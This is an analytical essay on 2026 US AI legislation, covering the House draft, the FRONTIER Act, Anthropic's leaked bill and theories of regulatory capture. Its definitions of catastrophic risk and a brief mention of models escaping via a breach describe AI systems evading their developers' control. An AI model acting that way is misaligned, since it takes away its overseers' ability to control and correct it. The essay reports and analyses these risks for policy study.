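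Its central term is "catastrophic risk". As the House's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* defines it, this is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will cause death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm also has to come about in one of these ways:

- The model gives help, not publicly available, with developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
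- It acts without meaningful human oversight and carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Hardly any of the harms that Gebru and Bender listed could meet this definition. The applicants suing Workday say they lost a chance at a job, which is neither an injury nor property damage as the draft uses those terms. A screening program that works as its owner intends is also still under human control. A wrongful arrest like Woodruff's would not count either.

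The thresholds further narrow who is covered by this part of the draft. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a "large frontier developer" must also have earned more than $500 million in the previous year. A company that sells hiring software but has not trained such a model would have no duties under this part, regardless of how many applicants the software rejected.

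Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework would state the level of risk at which they would act, how they test for it, how they protect the model's weights from theft, and how they decide whether to release a model or use it internally. They would also have to report critical safety incidents to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include loss of control, unauthorized access to the weights and a failure of the safeguards. They would be reportable even if nobody was hurt, whereas the comparable state laws often require actual harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

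Each large developer would also have to hire an independent verification organization, a private auditor licensed by CAISI. The auditor would check every six months whether the company was following its framework and whether the framework was good enough. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

In return, the draft would preempt, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. It would leave in place general laws, the common-law right to sue, and state laws on the use or deployment of AI, so a state could still bar employers from using discriminatory screening programs.

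The draft did cover some present harms. It would double the maximum fines for several kinds of fraud to $2 million and raise penalties when the offender used AI. Employers announcing a mass layoff would have to disclose whether AI was a substantial factor and estimate its share of the lost jobs. A whole title dealt with the workforce, but it consisted mostly of grants, statistics and studies, including a study of how the government might help workers displaced by AI. The strictest duties concerned catastrophe, and the draft contained no new protection against algorithmic discrimination.

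### The objections, and the sponsors' answer

Civil-rights groups objected to that omission at once. At a press conference that June, Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of advocacy groups, called it "unacceptable" to leave civil rights behind. She warned that faulty systems could shut people out of jobs, housing and health care or put them in prison, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption*. The consumer group Public Citizen listed harms that the draft omitted. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, accused the sponsors of trading away child safety, civil rights and consumer laws, as the Washington Examiner reported in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

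Whether the last charge holds depends on where development ends and use begins. More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter urging Congress to reject the preemption. They argued that the draft could override laws on models trained on copyrighted works or child abuse images, and laws meant to stop developers from building discrimination into a system. The Future of Privacy Forum considered the clause far narrower than the ten-year moratorium that the Senate had rejected 99 to 1 in July 2025, but found the line between development and use unclear. A state law about how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably survive. But if the same law required a company to train or test its chatbot differently before release, a court might decide that it regulated development.

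Trahan's office acknowledged in a document released with the draft that it would preempt California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, Roll Call reported. The draft would also preempt part of another California law, on watermarking AI-generated content. These requirements are close to the remedies that Gebru and Bender had asked for in 2023. In place of AB 2013, the draft offered a pilot program in which NIST would design a template for documenting models.

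The federal bill, whose toughest rules concerned catastrophe, would have suspended for three years a state law about something companies were already doing, without replacing it with anything comparable. This is the strongest evidence in the episode for the displacement view.

The sponsors explained their approach in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), from Obernolte's office. Obernolte wanted a federal framework that would protect Americans from "emerging risks" while promoting innovation. Trahan said the threats to security, safety and the workforce were not hypothetical but "here and growing by the day". Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, argued that fifty different state laws would help China and do little for consumers, and that the draft still let states protect children. Trahan's office also denied that the draft would weaken protection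 against catastrophe, saying it would turn the leading states' transparency and auditing rules into national standards (*Frequently Asked Questions, Great American AI Act*, from Trahan's office).

Obernolte and Trahan also insisted that an AI law would last only if both parties wrote it, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The need for bipartisan support may explain the draft's omission of discrimination better than the fellows or the open letters do. The Trump administration had already turned against disparate-impact liability, and few Republicans would have supported a bill that expanded it, but both parties could agree that a model should not help anyone build a nerve agent. The sponsors did not offer this explanation, and none of their published statements on the draft mentions discrimination.

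Even so, the draft pleased few people. The House Democrats' commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, liked the education provisions but objected to the "aggressive auditing regime".

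Groups worried about catastrophe also opposed the draft bill, which is hard to reconcile with the displacement view. If the two causes were simply competing for attention, these groups should have welcomed a bill that put their issue first. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safety rules, ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan not to block state laws. ARI also hosted the press conference at which Montoya-Boyer spoke and released the state lawmakers' letter. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but told Roll Call that state laws already did far more for children and consumers. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the bill was the best federal attempt so far at governing frontier models, but advised Congress not to pass it unless its preemption was narrowed.

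### The FRONTIER Act

The draft's six sponsors rewrote it over seven weeks and introduced it on 23 July 2026 as the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act, H.R. 9925. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach two days earlier, and Houchin cited the models' escape as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Obernolte's office. The danger that critics had called hypothetical in 2023 now had a recent example, although nobody had died.

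The new bill adopted only the parts of the draft that concerned the Commerce Department. The House text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) differs from the June version in who must comply, how quickly, and which state laws it would preempt.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the heaviest duties | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years |
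| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Outside review | Licensed auditor every six months | Yearly independent audit for large developers; the largest also need a licensed assessor that reports at least every six months |
| State laws preempted | Laws specifically regulating model development, for three years | Duties on developers about disclosure, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, with no end date |
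| Fraud and layoffs | Higher penalties; disclosure of AI's role in mass layoffs | Not covered |

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write minimum requirements for safety frameworks through notice and comment. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and up to 90 days on a full one. The secretary could renew the 90-day suspension only by making a new finding. No other federal power could be used to suspend a model on those grounds. This might prevent another export-control order like the one against Anthropic's models, if officials justified it on the same grounds.

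The bill's definition of catastrophe now requires the 50 deaths or injuries, or the $1 billion in damage, to come from a single incident. This change puts harm that builds up one person at a time, as with chatbots and suicide or biased medical software, even further from the bill's reach.

Yet the bill would take much less power from the states. It expressly lets them regulate companies that use AI through civil-rights, consumer-protection and privacy law, protect minors, and set rules for their own agencies. It targets the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Trahan's office. California's training-data law appears to survive, because the bill preempts requirements to disclose information about training only if they relate to catastrophic risk.

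The change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had opposed the June draft but called the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)" for dealing with frontier AI. In *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, Trahan's office credited the group's criticism for the narrower clause. The office has an obvious interest in that account, but the texts of the two bills do show that the clause was narrowed.

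In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI still objected that the Act would preempt state laws immediately, although the market for licensed assessors could take years to develop. It also objected that the preemption would be permanent, and feared that courts might apply it to ordinary safety problems affecting patients and consumers. The Act's text gives some grounds for this fear. One clause covers the reporting of "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and gives examples, but does not limit such incidents to catastrophic ones. A state law requiring developers to report when a medical chatbot injured an adult might therefore be challenged.

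ARI's remaining objection is to how the bill treats catastrophic risk. The bill considers a risk acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh it, given the probability and size of both. Suppose a developer sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The expected loss is $1 billion, so the model could pass if the developer anticipated $2 billion in benefits. The developer would make this judgment first and would gain from finding the risk acceptable. An outside assessor would review the largest developers' safeguards, and the secretary could step in if disaster were imminent. Even with these checks, a standard this flexible suggests that fear of extinction has not taken over Congress.

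The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and it had gone no further by early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Eleven other or overlapping AI measures cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Anthropic's draft bill became public in October.

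In late November, news outlets reported two House plans that would set minimum federal requirements and let states keep or adopt stronger laws. Civil-rights groups had objected strongly to the June draft because it traded away stronger state protections for federal action on catastrophic risk. The House plans would avoid that trade, but they would also give companies less of the uniformity that they and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors want. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

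### How far the bills support the view

The critics were right that the requirements in the leading House proposals focus on catastrophic risk. The most detailed duties in the June draft concern catastrophe, and the FRONTIER Act contains little else. Someone harmed by a biased hiring program would gain nothing from either. This is a change from 2022, when the White House's main statement on AI was about discrimination and privacy.

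It is harder to show that concern about catastrophe caused Congress to neglect other harms, because Congress was already failing to deal with them. In July 2022, before ChatGPT was released, a House committee voted 53 to 2 for a privacy bill that would have banned discriminatory uses of personal data and required large companies to assess their algorithms. It never reached the floor, partly because Speaker Nancy Pelosi and other Californians objected that it would preempt their state's privacy law. A successor bill in 2024 also failed for reasons unrelated to extinction risk. In June its sponsors removed its civil-rights provisions to win Republican support, but civil-rights groups turned against it, House Republican leaders still disliked it, and the committee canceled its vote.

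Congress has also done more about some present harms than about catastrophic risk. It enacted the TAKE IT DOWN Act in 2025. In January 2026 the Senate passed a bill letting victims sue people who make or share sexual deepfakes of them, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). Members have introduced at least five major bills on chatbots. Congress has done less about discrimination, but it has also done little about catastrophic risk, for which it has not enacted any general duty for developers. This pattern looks more like a partisan dispute over civil rights than a conflict between the interests of present and future victims.

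The claim that catastrophic-risk rules suit the companies has somewhat better support. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state proposals failed, while more modest ones that resembled industry practice became law. A large developer that already publishes a safety framework would lose little by having to publish one, and might gain a great deal if Congress then stopped the states from requiring more. The industry's complaints about audits suggest that the rules would still burden it somewhat.

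The displacement argument is therefore most convincing on preemption. A bill about catastrophic risk harms people with other concerns about AI if it cancels laws that protect them. The June draft would have cancelled California's training-data rules. Consumer groups, state lawmakers and AI safety advocates criticized the FRONTIER Act for seven weeks and got most of that problem removed, but they could not get the sponsors to add any protection against discrimination.

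## The view that industry sets the priorities

Some critics think the dispute over whether to prioritize near-term or catastrophic risks matters less than the power AI companies have over the rules for both. They expect companies to accept rules about either kind of risk that require little beyond what they already do, and to fight any that would be expensive to follow. Civil-rights groups and safety advocates could then each draw attention to their cause but gain little protection.

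In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on safety research. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, takes this as a sign that the companies had persuaded the government to follow their lead on safety. It also points out that much of the industry was fighting SB 1047 that same month. The California bill would have imposed basic documentation and review duties on developers of a very narrow class of advanced models. Critics writing in Tech Policy Press want remedies that would reduce companies' power over every kind of AI harm: outright bans on the worst abuses, testing before and after release, limits on data collection, and stronger antitrust enforcement.

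### Stigler's theory and Carpenter's test

The academic basis for this view is the theory of regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the regulated industry or another special interest at the public's expense. The economist George Stigler gave the theory its best-known form in 1971, when he wrote that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies this passage to AI.

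Stigler treated regulation as something that industries buy and politicians sell. Industries want things that only a government can provide, such as subsidies or limits on new competitors, and politicians want votes and money. The public could in principle outbid an industry, but each person has too little at stake. Suppose a rule costs each of 130 million households $2 a year and passes the $260 million to four companies. Each company gains $65 million, enough to pay for a lot of lobbying, while a household has little reason to spend even an hour to save $2.

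Stigler tested this on the weight limits American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railroads wanted low limits because trucks were taking their short-distance freight, and farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. The limits did tend to be higher where farmers had more trucks and railroads had less short-distance traffic to lose.

*Law Proofing the Future* says regulatory capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators and a few firms hold most of the resources. Frontier AI fits this description well. In Stigler's model, established companies often want strict rules that keep out rivals, and opponents of AI regulation accuse the leading laboratories of seeking such rules. Later scholars extended the theory to companies that want weak rules or none.

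Groups other than AI companies could also capture a regulator. For example, an agency that resisted pressure from OpenAI might still protect lawyers from competition. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of many established groups, including lawyers, health-care providers and media companies, and treats their influence as a separate danger for any central AI regulator.

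People often infer capture from the fact that a rule suits an industry. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter considers this inadequate, because officials may have adopted the rule on its merits, and the public may gain from it too. Carpenter's test, published in 2013, requires an investigator to do three things:

1. Define what the public interest required, in terms specific enough for someone else to dispute.
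2. Show that policy moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted.
3. Show that the industry intended this and acted in a way that plausibly helped to cause it.

California's frontier-model laws show how hard the first step is. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 after strong opposition from industry, and a year later he signed the milder SB 53. Several large developers already published the kind of safety framework that SB 53 requires. Policy had moved toward what the companies wanted, and they had pushed for that. But Newsom objected that SB 1047 singled out models for their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. If he was right, the milder law may have served the public better, and Carpenter would not call the change capture.

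### Interviews with policy experts

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, held in January and February 2024. The paper defines capture much as Carpenter does, as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and goes against the public interest. The experts included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, think-tank staff and grantmakers at a foundation. Four of the interviews were with people at European or British organizations. None of the experts contacted worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose models.

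Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and the experts stayed anonymous. The interviewer asked what AI regulation should achieve and what companies wanted from it, then showed a table of possible channels of influence and asked which ones mattered most.

| Channel | Interviews naming it, of 17 | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies influence which problems and solutions officials consider, for instance by warning that rules would let China win an AI race |
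| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists and executives meet officials privately, at dinners or at briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund university research or supply the computing power it needs |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold what officials would need to know, such as what data they trained a model on |
| Status | 7 | Officials defer to executives because of their technical reputation or fame |
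| Media capture | 7 | Companies influence the press coverage that officials read |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Companies or investors fund candidates who share their views |

Agenda-setting is the channel that affects priorities most directly, and the experts described companies using it on both kinds of risk. An AI ethics researcher complained that companies keep attention on the text and images their models generate, so that police, military and surveillance uses go unexamined. Others had seen companies press for rules on particular uses of AI instead of rules on the models themselves. Rules on uses can address near-term harm, but they place duties on the employer or hospital that uses a model rather than on its developer.

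On catastrophic risk, several experts worried about voluntary policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits the company to stronger safeguards as its models become more dangerous. A company that publishes such a policy early gives lawmakers a template. The 2025 laws in California and New York are consistent with this account, since they mainly require companies to publish a safety framework. Wei and colleagues add that such agenda-setting isn't always harmful, and a template from a well-informed company may be better than what a legislature would have written alone.

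Interviews are a sensible way to study this because most lobbying happens in private, and a former congressional staffer may have seen it. But the count of 15 is only the number of interviews in which experts considered agenda-setting important, after an interviewer gave them a list that included it. It doesn't measure how often companies set the agenda or whether any law changed as a result. The interviews also took place before AI companies and investors began spending heavily on elections, so experts might well rank donations higher today.

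Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They also disagreed about what the public interest was. They named 14 goals for regulation, and preventing harm was the only one that came up in more than seven interviews. Most of those who worried about future capture expected it to lead to rules that were too weak, or to no rules. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition.

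### Safety techniques as a form of influence

Officials who cannot test a model themselves rely on others to do it. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that this lets companies influence the law through engineering. The techniques companies develop to protect privacy, reduce bias or align models with human intentions also serve as "mechanisms of legal influence".

One of the paper's examples is synthetic data, which a program generates to resemble real records. A privacy law may cover only information about real people, so a company that trains on synthetic data can argue that the law does not apply to it. With catastrophic risk, a company might design a test of whether its model could help someone build a weapon. Officials with no test of their own might then adopt the company's as a voluntary standard. If the company passes, legislators may see less need for a binding rule.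 Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) summarize the paper similarly in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, writing that technical claims about safety can redirect oversight toward voluntary standards that favor AI firms.

The argument is useful because the same mechanism works for bias, privacy and loss of control. It can be right even if the techniques are real. A good weapons test is worth having no matter who designed it, and without such tests regulators would have little to require of companies. Showing capture in a particular case would require evidence that officials had been ready to impose something stricter and dropped it because of the company's technique.

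In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to measure influence from press coverage. They used research and media reports to build a taxonomy of 27 mechanisms in five categories, then found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common categories were "discourse and epistemic influence", which concerns how companies frame the debate, and "elusion of law", which covers violations and contentious readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labor law. The most common justification for capture in the articles was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape and appeals to the national interest.

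Birhane and colleagues call the situation an emergency, but these counts are weak support for that claim. They explain in their summary that the articles came from coverage of four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. None of these was an American lawmaking process. A press review also captures only what reporters noticed and editors printed. Reporters hear the slogan about innovation at every summit, but they seldom learn what a lobbyist asked a committee aide to delete. The taxonomy is also broad enough to count a company's violation of copyright law, which may be serious without involving any influence over a regulator.

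Both studies describe how companies try to influence AI policy, and Wei and colleagues give good reason to think framing matters more than crude pressure. Neither study follows a particular bill from a company's request to its final text.

### The bill Anthropic circulated in Congress

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a leaked confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, the 37-page draft was last edited on 29 September and never mentions Anthropic. But Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, confirmed that the company had shared the text with a small number of congressional offices.

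The draft's main terms were these:

- **Coverage.** It would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53, and it included a $500 million revenue test.
- **Evaluation.** Outside evaluators would assess the models every 180 days. They would register with the Commerce Department, and the developer could pay them a fee that stayed the same whatever they found. If they discovered an imminent risk, they would have 72 hours to tell the department.
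- **Blocking.** The Commerce Department could ask a federal court in Washington to suspend a model for an initial 45 days. It would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the House bills' thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion, caused by a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
- **State law.** States could no longer impose their own rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation. Their laws on child safety, civil rights, privacy and consumer protection would survive.

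Safety advocates thought the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a dangerous model on a preliminary finding, while Anthropic's draft would require the department to win in court first. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, notes that the judge would give no deference to the department or to the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm a suspension would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

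The other main complaint was that evaluators could certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would license those who assess the largest developers. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest, least bothersome audits. The Commerce Department would have no power to set standards for evaluators later or to define what counts as a safe model. Only Congress could tighten the rules, because state law would also be preempted.

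Hashim also found parts of the draft better than the FRONTIER Act, including its provisions on company security, models that break containment, and using AI to automate AI research. The draft's revenue threshold was also far below the $5 billion at which the FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties begin.

Cimino answered the critics within days. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that he called the preemption wording "not precise enough" and said the company would rewrite it. The new version would make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the full statement, in which Cimino defended court approval as a guard against abuse of a substantial power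 and compared it with how courts handle urgent workplace dangers. But he agreed that the burden of proof must not be so high that the government never uses the power. He also said that the damage thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them.

Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, objected that workplace hazards are ordinary dangers that a court can weigh against benefits, while a mistake with a frontier model might be irreversible. He wanted the government to be able to block a model first and argue in court afterwards.

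On 7 December Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a long post that some congressional offices had asked for the company's policy framework in legislative language, and that his team had gone beyond that task. He had not read the text himself, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). The Chinese news site Phoenix reports in 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026) that Amodei accepted responsibility for two mistakes: the team had made the text look like a complete bill, and had drafted the preemption clause too broadly.

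The post also describes how Amodei lobbied over SB 1047 in 2024. He judged that Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was neutral. So he wrote several alternative structures for the bill, discussed them with its sponsor, drafted most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments and telephoned the governor. The legislature adopted several of Anthropic's proposals, but Newsom still vetoed the bill. Amodei also wrote that for every opinion article he published, he made many similar efforts in private. Some readers asked why the head of a private company was designing American laws.

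### Applying Carpenter's test to the draft

The leak allows a rare comparison between what a company asked for in public and in private. Anthropic based the draft on a framework it had published on 10 June 2026. Under the framework, governments could block models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", and fines would be tied to global revenue (*Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, The Next Web). The company also wanted mandatory independent testing (Quartz, 2026) and told Congress not to override state rules without a "rigorous" federal law (Reuters, in the Miami Herald, 2026).

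The private draft kept the testing and the power to block, but required an imminent disaster and a court's approval, and did not set penalty amounts. This gives some support to Wei and colleagues' observation that many companies are less keen on regulation in private than in public.

The motive is less clear. Two days after Anthropic published its framework, the Commerce Department used export controls against two of its models. Hashim reads the draft as the company's attempt to protect itself from a capricious government. Such protection is in the company's commercial interest, but other developers and their customers also have reason to want a judge involved before officials can shut down a product. Whether the draft fails the first step of Carpenter's test therefore depends on whether one worries more about dangerous models or arbitrary government.

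The draft does not meet the second step, because Congress has not adopted it. It is good evidence of attempted influence, and it would become evidence of capture if its weaker terms became law and the sponsors would otherwise have kept the stronger ones. One report offers tentative evidence that a company can have that kind of influence over a bill. In late October Newsquawk (2026), a financial news service, relayed a claim by the Washington outlet Punchbowl that disagreements with Anthropic had put a bipartisan Senate bill on advanced AI on hold. The claim came from unnamed sources and does not show whether Anthropic wanted a stronger or weaker bill.

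The episode also makes it harder to treat "industry" as a single actor. While its draft was alarming safety advocates in Washington, Anthropic was backing state laws stricter than SB 53. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, it supported a Massachusetts Senate bill that OpenAI objected to. OpenAI preferred a requirement like the one in Illinois. When companies disagree, legislators have more freedom than Stigler's theory suggests, at least if one of the companies will accept a stronger bill. Still, Amodei thought a bill needed the consent of at least one of the companies it would regulate.

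### Who supplies evidence to federal agencies

The main evidence against this view concerns notice and comment. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner warned in 2010 of "information capture", in which well-resourced companies submit so much technical material that regulators and other participants cannot keep up. If this were happening in AI policy, business comments would probably be unusually dense with evidence.

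Tran and colleagues found the reverse. They collected 40 federal dockets on AI, the public files for proposed rules or requests for information, from 10 agencies. They kept only dockets that had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. These had received 13,698 comments. Removing very short submissions, mass mailings and duplicates left 2,664. Businesses wrote 709 of these, the largest share. The researchers checked a language model's output against 101 documents they had annotated by hand, then used the model to extract the sources each comment cited.

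Longer comments contain more citations, so the researchers used a regression to compare commenters at equal length. The regression also accounted for differences between dockets and for organizations that commented repeatedly. In the model, a typical business comment of average length has about four citations. Multiplying that number by each group's ratio gives the figures for the other groups.

| Commenter | Citations relative to business | Expected citations at average length |
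|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |
| Civil society organization | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |

Businesses cited less than every other group except individuals. They relied mostly on websites, and universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate businesses did. More than half of all self-citations came from 38 organizations, including 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses, so businesses did not stand out for citing themselves. When they cited their own research, however, 64% of it had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities.

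This seriously weakens the claim that companies use public comments to overwhelm agencies with research. It is weaker evidence against the broader view that industry sets the priorities. Experts mentioned information overload in only one of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews, but nine named information management, which means withholding information. A company that withholds what it knows would also file a comment with few sources. Wagner was concerned about the volume of material, so comparing comments at equal length leaves out part of her concern.

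Some industry evidence may also be submitted by trade associations rather than by individual businesses. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, and Tran and colleagues suspect that firms describe their experience while their associations make the legal case. Citation counts leave out unsourced technical claims, including those based on data that only the company has.

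The study could not test whether any of these comments changed a rule, because many of the dockets never produced one. Early studies of other federal rules found no special advantage for business, but later work by the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. More recently, Alexander Love examined 854 rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Love thinks agencies often cite comments from well-resourced groups to show that they considered the objections before rejecting them, since a court may later check.

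The study also excludes private meetings, which probably matter more for AI than comments do, because so little AI policy has gone through notice and comment. For example, when the FRONTIER Act's sponsors rewrote the June draft, they narrowed the preemption of state law, as a consumer group had publicly asked, but they also raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties tenfold. The two published texts do not show who asked for the higher threshold.

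## The view that both kinds of risk are used to justify too much regulation

Opponents of new AI rules think the people worried about biased hiring software and the people worried about runaway models both make the mistake of wanting the government to restrict a technology before anyone knows what harm it will do or what the restriction will cost. These opponents include officials in the 2025 White House, scholars at free-market think tanks, and investors such as Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large stakes in AI start-ups. Most accept that AI can hurt people, but they want courts to deal with the harm under existing law, and many want Congress to stop the states from adding new rules.

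Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, set out the political side of the argument in a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle, who noticed that two groups supported bans on Sunday liquor sales. Baptists wanted the bans on moral grounds, while bootleggers wanted them because they sold more when the legal shops were closed. According to Andreessen, the Baptists of AI sincerely fear extinction, hate speech or mass unemployment, and the bootleggers are executives who would profit if regulation kept out their competitors. He expected the bootleggers to win. If he is right, both near-term and catastrophic dangers get attention partly because they are useful to somebody. Andreessen has a financial interest too, since his firm does better if start-ups face few rules.

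### The case for waiting

Regulators who act early have to predict which uses of AI will be harmful. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), Lyons doubts that they can. The FDA can measure a drug's dangers because the drug's chemistry is fixed, but a language model responds to an almost unlimited range of inputs, and even its developers can't predict or eliminate its false statements. Lyons concludes that a federal certificate of safety would mostly give the public false confidence.

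This is a good argument against certifying a model as safe, but a weaker argument against testing it for particular dangers. Lyons praises Anthropic for discovering Mythos's hacking ability in its own tests and limiting access to the model, so some tests evidently reveal useful information. Uncertainty can also be a reason for caution if the worst outcome is bad enough.

*Rules for Robots*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, another free-market group, proposes four steps for regulators to take before they regulate: show that a problem exists, define the desired outcome, list the alternatives and rank them. For the first step, the regulator must show a substantial and usually systemic market failure, not just a few bad examples, and find its cause. If facial recognition software misidentifies one race more often, for instance, the remedy may be better training data rather than staff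 who correct each mistake.

Investigators can meet this standard for bias by counting errors, but that method does not work for a catastrophe that has never happened. The institute partly concedes the point, writing that existential risks may need "special and potentially more aggressive solutions".

Supporters of light regulation also think agencies have an incentive to be too cautious. Congress will hold hearings if the FDA approves a drug that kills people, but when people die because the FDA delayed a drug, their families may never know that it would have saved them. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that a 1962 law requiring drug companies to prove that their products worked had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. Other economists disputed how much of the fall the law had caused. AI regulation might similarly prevent a useful diagnostic program from being built,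 without patients knowing what they had missed.

But this argument applies mainly to agencies that can keep a product off the market, and no federal statute gives any agency that power over general-purpose models. Elected officials may instead regulate too little before a disaster, because voters rarely reward them for preventing one.

Another concern is that compliance costs weigh more on small companies. A $2 million annual audit would take 0.004% of revenue at a company earning $50 billion, but 20% at a start-up earning $10 million. Lyons therefore wasn't surprised when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Senate for a federal licensing scheme in 2023, though he doesn't doubt that Altman's fears were sincere.

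The size of this problem depends on how legislators write the law. California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and the FRONTIER Act sets its highest threshold at $5 billion. The cost argument is more persuasive against Colorado's 2024 act, which covered ordinary businesses that used AI in important decisions. Even that act exempted some businesses with fewer than 50 employees from the heavier duties.

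Separate state laws multiply these costs. A January 2026 Department of Justice memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*, quotes President Trump's complaint that state regulation creates "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", which is especially hard on start-ups. A company can often reduce the paperwork by following the strictest state's rule everywhere, but legislators in California may then decide what people in Texas can buy.

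### Sacks and Anthropic

The best-known dispute over this view began with an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. According to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, he described AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" and urged companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's fears.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied on 14 October 2025. He accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 the month before.

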